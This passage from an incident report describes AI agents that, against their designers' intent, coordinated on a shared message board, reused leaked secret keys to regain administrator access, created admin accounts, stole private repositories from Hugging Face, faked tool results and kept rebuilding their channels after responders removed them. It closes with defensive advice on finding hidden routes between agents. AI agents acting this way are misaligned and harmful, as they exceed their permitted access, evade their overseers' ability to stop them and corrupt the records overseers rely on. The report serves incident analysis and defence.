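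Responders had to remove the agents' access more than once. Rebuilding the software service erased the old board, but agents in the resumed tests created another by the next day. On 19 July, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody could undo the agents' download of four private code repositories.

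### What the records allowed

Investigators could reconstruct most of this from the records OpenAI gave them, which included about 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 agent transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and estimated that the agents in these transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. They could identify which agent started the board, which ones gave orders and when hundreds joined the attack.

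The records still had gaps. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different logs, but they don't make this clear.

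The investigators also had far too much material to read in six days on site, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

### The arrangement nobody designed

OpenAI intended each of these agents to work alone, with no topology connecting them. In practice they shared a board, and something like a hierarchy developed on it. One agent sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The role could also pass from one agent to another. The coordinator had taken over from the agent that started the board, which passed on its notes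 because the new coordinator had the same task and a larger budget.

This was an extreme case. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. In OpenAI's early tests, the model instructions and software used in its products could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Ordinary agents can still have connections that their designers overlooked. The firm's diagram might show every message passing through the orchestrator, while the mail agent and the payment agent can both edit the notes field in the supplier register. Planted text could then move from one agent to the other without passing through the orchestrator, and halting the orchestrator wouldn't close that route. The firm should list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including folders, calendars and software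 caches, and test whether its stop procedure closes each of these routes.
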